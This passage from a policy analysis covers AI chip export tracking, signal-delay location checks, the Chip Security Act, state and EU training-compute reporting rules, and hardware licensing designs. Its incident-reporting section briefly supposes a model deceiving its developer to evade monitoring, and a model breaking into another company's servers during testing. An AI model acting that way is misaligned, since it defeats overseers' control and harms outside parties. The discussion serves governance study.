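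The American and Malaysian records would be much more useful together. If exporters report sending 50,000 chips to Malaysia and data centres there report receiving 30,000, officials know where to start looking. Neither government could see the gap from its own list. The records still wouldn't cover later resales, so CNAS recommends that the US require a notice for re-exports and changes of ownership as well as exports. It thinks the Bureau of Industry and Security already has the power to do this.

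### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip registry relies on what people report, so it can be wrong if someone lies. Location verification checks a reported location by timing how long the chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. The owner can't easily make the chip seem closer to the server than it is, because signals can't travel faster than light.

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. No signal can go faster along the cable, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. The check has four steps:

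1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the calculation uses half the time:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

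If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so an owner who deliberately slows the signal makes the chip look more suspicious.

The result is a circle on the map, and regulators mainly want to know whether it includes China. A server in Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory. If a chip that is supposed to be across the strait in Malaysia answers in less than 19 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is a harder case because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local server in well under 2 milliseconds, which leaves little time for delays from slow equipment or indirect cables.

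This is more reliable than looking up a chip's internet address. Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, but it cautioned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere. Satellite positioning isn't much better, because the signals don't get through data centre walls well and are easy to fake, according to Transformer.

The equipment would be cheap compared with the chips. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates a global system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, roughly the price of 100 to 500 H100s. Updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers.

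A demonstration doesn't show how the method would perform with millions of chips, and the method has several known weaknesses. It depends on the chip's key staying secret and on the servers reporting truthfully. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that it also provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they have to be switched on and connected.

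A smuggler can also keep a chip offline so that the server can't locate it. A workable rule therefore has to require chips to respond regularly and treat a long silence as a warning. Noticing that a chip has stopped responding requires a list of the chips that should respond, which is one reason IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* combines the method with a central registry.

Chips that haven't been smuggled also miss check-ins. Suppose a million chips have to check in once a month and 2% fail to because of repairs or network faults. If smugglers have also taken 1,000 chips, officials get about 21,000 warnings, and only one in 21 involves a smuggled chip. Officials would do better to look for groups of missed check-ins, such as all of one customer's chips going offline in the same week and staying offline.

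Even accurate location checks do nothing to enforce the limits on renting. A chip that never leaves Malaysia will pass every check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before the November rule.

### Signals, inspections and promises

In a September 2026 study, Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared methods of tracking chips. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods, which included video inspections, inspections by mail, satellite positioning and chip-inventory software, all fell short on security.

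| Method | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay check | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Works only while the chip is switched on and connected |
| Physical inspection | The chip is in the building, and who seems to be running it | Expensive, slow and dependent on the host country's consent |
| Video inspection | Equipment appears to be in place | The owner can stage or fake the video |
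| Inventory software | Which chips report to the owner's system | The owner may be able to alter the reports |
| Company attestation | The company has made a formal statement | A dishonest company can lie |

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling to compare the two methods that qualified. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than checks by server. This is a strong result, although every scenario depends on the same basic model. It is also plausible, since a server can check thousands of chips before an inspector can reach a site. In 2025 the US had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council.

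Speed may matter as much as cost. If a shell company receives 2,000 chips a month and sends them all to China, an annual inspection might not reveal this until 24,000 have gone. A monthly signal check could reveal it after the first delivery or two. Neither would get the chips back, but the supplier could refuse the next order.

Inspections are still useful once a signal has raised a suspicion. An inspector can see chips that are switched off, read their labels, ask to see contracts and collect evidence for a prosecution. CSET concludes that the best system would probably rely on signal checks and add a few inspections. The 300-chip sample is a good use of those visits because it can also test whether the signal system is missing anything.

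The methods in the CSET study did not include company attestations, which verify nothing by themselves. Their value is mainly legal, because a manager who signs a false statement about where the chips are may be easier to prosecute than one who never had to report their location. Attestations therefore work best when a later check has a realistic chance of exposing false ones.

### The Chip Security Act

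The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make tracking a condition of export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year, instead of the 180 days in the first version, to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips going abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

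Chips must have the mechanism before export, and the checks happen afterward. The checks only give the government information, and the bill doesn't give anyone the ability to switch off a diverted chip.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on what the Commerce Department accepts as a mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. The department could set a strict rule requiring signal checks on every chip, or it could try to spare exporters by settling for signed statements. The word "reliable" in the bill should make signed statements hard to defend, but the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" gives the department some leeway.

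The inspection option also has a weakness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the practical point is sound, since owners can prepare for an inspection they expect. The department could fix this in its own rules, because periodic audits can still be unannounced.

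CBO expects the bill to require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security and to cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Those ten people would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. If they also had to follow up 21,000 warnings a month, each would have to handle about 100 every working day. The Atlantic Council, which supports the bill, says the bureau will need dedicated staff to respond to suspicious activity.

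The bill has come close to becoming law without a separate vote in either chamber. After the House committee passed it, senators added a companion version to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). It is due to be included in the final defence package, along with the AI Overwatch Act. Congress had not released the package's text by early December 2026. Eastland reported that the bill had changed very little and would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism".

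CSET found that inventory software is not secure enough. If the word "or" means that the rule would accept any inventory system, exporters could comply by using one that a dishonest owner might defeat.

#### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that the industry was demanding proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it.

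Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. In his account, which Infobae relays from MIT Technology Review, the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection would be weak evidence on its own.

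But Nvidia's later actions do support it. By December 2025 the company had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia released it as part of a service called Fleet Intelligence. In late November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the service. The company said it could track chips' locations for US government audits.

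This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible. The industry can still fairly say that nobody has tested it on every kind of customer. Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds, but C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group's investigation of smuggling routes, found that smugglers also obtain chips through other buyers, including universities. In 2025 Nvidia was also still working out how to support chips older than its Blackwell generation.

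Imperfect tracking can still be useful. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure location check would give officials earlier warnings and raise a smuggler's risk of being caught. That is right as long as officials treat a passed check as only weak evidence that a chip hasn't been smuggled. If they inspected less because the software reported no problems, a smuggler who could fool it would be less likely to be caught than if there were no check.

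### Privacy and buyers' trust

By itself, a signal check reveals only that a particular chip is within a certain distance of the server, and nothing about the customer's data or calculations. Under the 2025 version of the bill, location data would stay with companies, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Besides network delays, Fleet Intelligence gathers each chip's power use, temperature and configuration and sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF. This information helps a data centre find faulty equipment, but power use over several weeks could also show when a company is training a large model. A law meant only to establish a chip's location could require the software to send only the signed answer. A registry raises a similar concern, because a list of who holds which chips would be valuable to competitors and spies.

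Tracking software can also have security flaws. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) complains that putting the bill in the defence package has prevented proper debate. Its subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface", refers to the parts of a system that hackers can target. Lava could see the chips' models and identity numbers because their owners had left an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, and it also found a serious flaw in the tool that let outsiders crash the monitoring. That tool is separate from Fleet Intelligence, but a compulsory system would give attackers a reason to look for similar mistakes in far more data centres.

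Foreign buyers may fear that American officials could do more than locate their chips. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors", and the company has denied that its chips have backdoors or a kill switch. Signal checks don't require a backdoor or a kill switch, but a government in Asia or Europe has to trust future software updates as well as the current version. Foster has also announced a stricter bill that would require each chip to verify a licence before operating.

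Buyers who dislike tracking could turn to Huawei, which would defeat part of the controls' purpose. That threat seems limited for now, since Huawei's chips are less capable and it has sold few abroad. Some buyers might welcome tracking if it helped them get chips sooner. The Atlantic Council describes the bill as a step towards "trusted trade", in which exporters can show where their chips are without slowing down sales.

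It also suggests that an independent organisation act as a monitor between the chipmaker and the US government. This monitor could run the servers and tell officials only which chips had failed a check. Customers could then avoid telling the government where all their hardware is, but they would have to trust the monitor and its security.

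## Requiring reports on large training runs

Officials can't learn from location checks which models a chip is helping to train, so some governments also require AI developers to file reports. The European Union and three US states have made different choices about who must report, what triggers a report, when it is due, what it contains and who may read it. All four use training compute to decide which developers must report, but only the EU requires a developer to show how much compute it used.

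### Estimating the size of a training run

The standard estimate for a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

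Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 in the US state laws.

The formula can mislead when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion in the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, while using 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, far above it. The smaller result is much closer to the work the chips did, so a reporting rule should require the number of operations performed and not let developers or officials calculate it from the model's total parameter count.

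Another method estimates a run's operations from the hardware used. At peak 16-bit speed, DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours would come to about 10^25 operations, so the run achieved about a third of that maximum.

### Developer or compute provider

A compute provider can usually make only the hardware estimate, because its billing records don't show the number of parameters or tokens. If DeepSeek had rented its chips, a provider that assumed peak speed would have reported about three times the true figure. The provider also can't see chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

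The developer knows the total but may want to understate it. Sastry and colleagues therefore include reports from both developers and compute providers among their policy options. If a developer declares 4 × 10^25 operations and its providers' records allow for at most 2 × 10^25, officials know that some of the compute came from elsewhere or that one of the reports is wrong. The comparison is less useful when the records allow for more than the developer declared, because a customer may rent far more compute than it needs for one run and use the rest for something else. Proving how much compute a particular run used would require checks on the chips themselves.

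All four laws place the reporting duty on developers. This is simpler, but it gives officials no independent figure to compare with the developer's own.

### Executive Order 14110

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, their protections against theft, who held the weights and how the model did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

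The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. That is roughly the combined peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to collect the reports every quarter and to ask about plans for the next six months.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished its rule. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). By then states had begun to pass their own laws.

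### What the EU and the states require

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the notice to show that the model meets the threshold. A lower figure of 10^23 helps to identify general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains, but reaching it doesn't trigger the notice requirement.

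According to the Act's recitals, developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The notice may still come late. Suppose a developer commits to a run on the day it starts, using 20,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. The run reaches 10^25 operations after about 15 days, just after the notice is due. With 100,000 H100s, it takes about three days, and the Commission might hear about it a week and a half later. A drafter who wants notice before training has to set a deadline before the start date, such as 30 days ahead.

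The three US laws closely resemble each other. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of SB 315's duties start a year later. All three define a "frontier developer" by the 10^26 threshold and place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

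| Law | Before or during training | Before or at release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or knowing that the model will | Technical documentation, which officials can request | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Nothing about a particular run | Public transparency report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
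| New York RAISE Act | Large developers file a statement about the company | Public transparency report | Report within 72 hours, plus a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers file a statement about the company | Public transparency report | Same deadlines as New York |

The company statements that large developers file in New York and Illinois come before training, but they contain almost nothing about it. A developer gives its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and renews the statement every two years in New York or every year in Illinois. Between renewals, it could start new training runs without telling either state. New York opened its filing portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

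The states also differ on when a company first counts as a frontier developer. California and New York include anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Illinois left those words out. If a company starts a run in January that will pass 10^26 operations in April, New York can expect a statement by January, while the company could argue that Illinois has to wait until April.

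The transparency reports describe the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. None of the three laws requires the developer to state how much compute it used. A reader can infer that the total exceeded 10^26 but can't tell whether it was twice or fifty times that. New York's new AI office can consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for the figure without new legislation.

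Because a model can cause harm before release, the states also require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the office's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. Three months is a long time to wait for a summary if a model might be dangerous from its first week of use.

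Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, which Latham & Watkins describes as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The audit could expose a company that publishes a framework and ignores it, but it isn't designed to measure a training run.

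Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The states' main penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses 10^26 operations must still publish reports and disclose incidents, but the states cannot fine it under those provisions if it fails to.

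### Which incidents developers have to report

The three states share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

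These laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

The definition leaves out some events that officials would surely want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service steals a leading model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft doesn't appear to qualify, even though a warning would be most useful at that point. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats such a theft as a serious incident and gives signatories five days to report it.

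If a model broke into another company's servers during testing, the break-in could also fall outside the state definition. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer. A drafter could fix both gaps by listing theft of weights and unauthorised access to outside systems as separate kinds of incident, whatever harm they cause.

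The deadlines also depend on when the reporting period begins. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating. If engineers find strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 20 March, the New York report is due on 4 March, but a company that counts only the confirmation as a discovery would have until 4 April to report to California. Early reports contain more mistakes, but a short deadline does little harm because all three states let the developer file an amended version.

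### Whether training compute is a good proxy for risk

Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, it is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to the risk.

The best-known critique is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, concluded that the thresholds in force at the time were shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that better data and methods keep changing what developers can get from a given amount of compute, and that nobody can predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B although it is less than a twentieth of the size. By the standard estimate, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth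 as much compute to train.

Hooker prefers thresholds that move as models change, combined with other measures of risk. Her employer, Cohere, develops models and so had an interest in the debate, but the comparisons between models don't depend on that interest.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and argue that it should serve only as a first filter to pick out models for officials to examine. Tests and risk assessments should then determine what precautions a model needs. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it to some extent, and small companies rarely use enough to be affected. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but they require a finished or partly trained model, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

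Much of the disagreement is about which mistakes matter. If a filter flags a harmless model, the result is a short notice and perhaps some testing. Heim and Koessler's argument addresses this mistake well. Hooker's examples raise more concern about the opposite mistake, in which a dangerous model stays below the threshold and nobody examines it.

The EU's rules allow for the threshold wrongly including some models and missing others. A developer can argue in its notice that a model above the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk, though the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if there are new reasons.

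California's SB 53 has no such provision. The legislature narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations causes a disaster, the law encourages its developers to report the incident but doesn't require them to.

### How better methods erode a threshold

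Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. After three years, what once took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A developer could then match a model that triggered every one of these laws without triggering any of them.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

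| Annual improvement in efficiency | Compute needed after three years for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

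The erosion may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help most at large scale. But even at the slowest rate in the table, an ability that once required 10^26 FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold in about four years, which is a short time for a law.

Regulators could respond by changing the threshold, but the direction depends on their goal. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years if efficiency triples annually. To cover only the most advanced models, it would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^27 over the same period if training compute keeps doubling every six months. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 1,700, so no single threshold could serve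 both goals.

California has mostly chosen to have its rules track the frontier. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year how to update the law's definitions so that they cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but now only the legislature can do so. Lawmakers acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law might then be needed.

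A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would define a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute to train. As computing gets cheaper, the cost test will catch fewer models that the operations test misses. Once 10^26 operations cost $50 million, for example, a developer paying ordinary prices would reach the operations threshold after spending only half of the $100 million.

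### Specialised models, reinforcement learning and run-time compute

The state laws cover only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many kinds of tasks, so they exclude a model trained only to design proteins, however much compute it uses. Executive Order 14110 addressed this gap with a lower threshold for biological data, which none of the three states has copied. A low threshold for a narrow type of model covers fewer harmless projects than a low threshold for all AI, but lawmakers have to know in advance which types to worry about.

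Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to calculate. In this kind of training, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a model with 405 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 2 trillion of them, the total is

(405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10 × 10^12 + 6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

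Counting only the tokens that the model learned from gives 4.9 × 10^24 operations. The difference is large enough to move a model across the EU threshold. The EU Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data towards the total, and this probably covers the attempts that a model produces during reinforcement learning. The state laws expressly count reinforcement learning but don't specify whether this includes producing the attempts.

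The California and New York statutes are also unclear about models that pass between companies. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the combined total is above 10^26. But both states define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and neither company has used that much. The statutes also say that the total includes both the original run and later changes, so a court could reasonably decide that the second company is covered. A drafter could settle this by requiring a report from whoever makes the change that takes the total above 10^26.

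Training thresholds do not count the compute a model uses once it is running. By the same estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it works through a hard problem for a million tokens before answering, it uses a thousand times as much. This extra reasoning can make a model considerably better at mathematics or programming, so a company with many chips may get dangerous results from a model below the training threshold.

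A hardware threshold could cover this case. Heim and Koessler note that a duty can also apply to anyone who has a certain amount of computing infrastructure, which they could use to train or run models. Executive Order 14110 used such a threshold to require reports on computing clusters. The requirement would also have covered many companies with no interest in frontier AI, so it makes more sense to ask cluster owners for a brief declaration than to require safety tests from them.

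### Regulating companies by size

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers should regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. A company would qualify based on something like its annual spending on AI research and development, and its duties would cover how it handles security, testing and internal use across all its models. It couldn't avoid these duties by splitting a training run or moving compute from training to reasoning.

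A company's size seems a better basis than a compute threshold for continuing duties such as protecting weights. How careful a company is about security doesn't depend on whether one of its models passes 10^26 operations, and thieves may want its research as much as any one model. A size test is weaker against a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model, which is also the case that compute thresholds handle worst.

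The states use revenue alongside compute to decide which developers count as large, so a start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and still have too little revenue to qualify. It would not have to provide a safety framework, a company statement or quarterly summaries, even though its spending would put it among the leading developers. A threshold based on research spending would cover this company, but research spending is easier to disguise than revenue because accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as research.

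### Keeping the reports secret

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could leak sensitive strategic and commercial information. A detailed report on a training run might reveal where the chips are, how the developer protects them and what the model can do. A foreign intelligence service that obtained every developer's reports could work out who was ahead, when the next models were due and whose weights would be easiest to steal. The summaries of risks from internal use may be the most sensitive, since they can describe the abilities of models that the public doesn't know exist.

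All three states exempt incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public-records laws, and they restrict which staff can see the summaries. Officials may still pass incident reports to other parts of government. California and Illinois require them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security when they do, while New York leaves this to their discretion. The public will get only anonymised annual totals, starting with California in 2027. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, which reveals much less than the notices it is based on.

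*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing helps because an official who sees only one developer's report might attribute a failure to bad luck when another developer has had the same failure.

Pooling reports in one system can make espionage easier or harder, depending on whether offices keep their own copies. Suppose a developer files the same report with four offices, each of which has a 5% chance of a breach per year. If the breaches are independent, the annual chance that at least one office leaks the report is about 19%. Moving all reports to a single, equally secure system would cut this to 5%, but a breach would expose every developer at once. If the offices also kept their own copies, the shared system would be a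 fifth target and the chance would rise to about 23%.

A regulator can reduce the damage from a data breach by collecting less information. To apply a threshold, it needs the total number of operations, perhaps only as a range such as 10^25 to 10^26. It doesn't need the numbers of parameters and tokens, which would help a competitor copy the training method. Developers could keep those details on their own premises for officials to inspect. Illinois lets developers impose similar conditions on auditors, including on-site review and limits on copying.

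This leaves the records with the company that has the most reason to change them after an accident. The company could file a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record on the day it reports. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the record's contents. An inspector who later reads the record can recompute the code to check whether anyone has changed the record.

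## Limiting and checking use through the chip itself

A fingerprint can show that a developer changed its training record after filing it, but not whether the record was accurate when filed. The chips that did the training could provide better evidence, and they could also block forbidden jobs. Most of the mechanisms for this exist only as designs, and Nvidia has publicly rejected any that would let someone switch off its chips remotely.

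Inspectors in a data centre need to rely on the hardware because they would find no physical trace of which calculations the chips had done. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

### Operating licences

Offline licensing, in which a chip needs a new authorisation after a fixed number of operations, relies on a digital permit called an operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how it would work:

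1. Before the sale, the manufacturer builds in a counter and a way to check the licensing authority's signature.
2. The authority signs a licence for a certain number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds those operations to its allowance.
4. The allowance shrinks as the chip works.
5. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets another licence.

According to Ansari, a design from the think tank RAND would cut a chip's performance to 1% of its normal level when its licence expired. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of a processor the customer already has.

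The licence has to expire by itself because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. The authority stops a chip by not renewing its licence.

The size of the allowance determines how much computation diverted chips can still perform. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 10^21 operations in a month. If someone diverted 10,000 chips that had just received a month's allowance, they could still perform 10^25 operations, enough to reach the EU's reporting threshold. A one-day allowance would cut that to about 3 × 10^23, but a two-day fault at the licensing authority would then stop every chip that depended on it.

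A counter also can't distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast. The authority could require a separate licence for very large training runs and grant it only to developers that had passed an audit. But the chip would then have to detect that it was part of such a run, which is much harder than counting operations.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip, so that its security doesn't depend on a single part. Each block would control an essential function and check licences independently. Ansari cites a design with about 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need more transistors once engineers add protection against physical attacks. An earlier version of the proposal, which relied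 on firmware (the software built into a device) and on security hardware that chips already have, would be quicker to introduce but less secure.

### Limits on linking chips

The chips in a large training run have to exchange data quickly. RAND's "fixed set" proposal would let each chip communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, called a pod, and much more slowly with anything outside it. Ansari describes one proposal that would limit communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte a second.

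The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending them at 1 GB a second would take more than 13 minutes. In ordinary large-scale training, chips exchange updates every few seconds, so a run spread over several pods would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

This advantage is shrinking. Researchers have developed training methods that need far less communication, and start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows yet whether these methods can match frontier training. Al Ramiah and colleagues include link limits in their proposal but call the limits' long-term value "increasingly questionable".

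The limit could also slow scientific simulations that need many connected chips. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing this other work. Regulators therefore have no good basis for choosing 1 GB a second over 10.

Link limits may be more useful for exempting small users. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that people who can prove their chips are in small, poorly connected clusters might not have to explain what they run on them. A university laboratory could then keep its work private.

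### Approval by several parties

A chip could also require several digital signatures before it joins a very large training run. The manufacturer would install the approving parties' public keys before the sale, and the parties would sign or refuse just before the run. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

The number of signatures required determines who has power over the chips. Suppose five approvers each respond in time to 90% of acceptable requests, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing each approver's signing key. If these events are independent, the results are as follows.

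| Signatures required | Chance that an acceptable run gets approval in time | Chance that thieves can approve a run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three signatures looks like the best compromise here, but real approvers wouldn't be independent. Governments in the same alliance might refuse the same requests, and one software flaw could expose several keys.

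Different decisions may also need different approval rules. If any one government can renew a chip's ordinary operating licence, no single government can shut the chip down, whereas requiring all of them to approve gives each a veto. A sensible system would require one government's signature for everyday use and a majority for an exceptionally large run.

No prototype exists. Ansari lists several unanswered questions, including who chooses the approvers, how they store their keys and what happens when an approver doesn't reply.

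### Training records that an inspector can test

Workload verification doesn't have to stop a training run. Its purpose is to let an inspector find out later what the chips did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the best-known method:

1. During training, the chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and makes a fingerprint of it.
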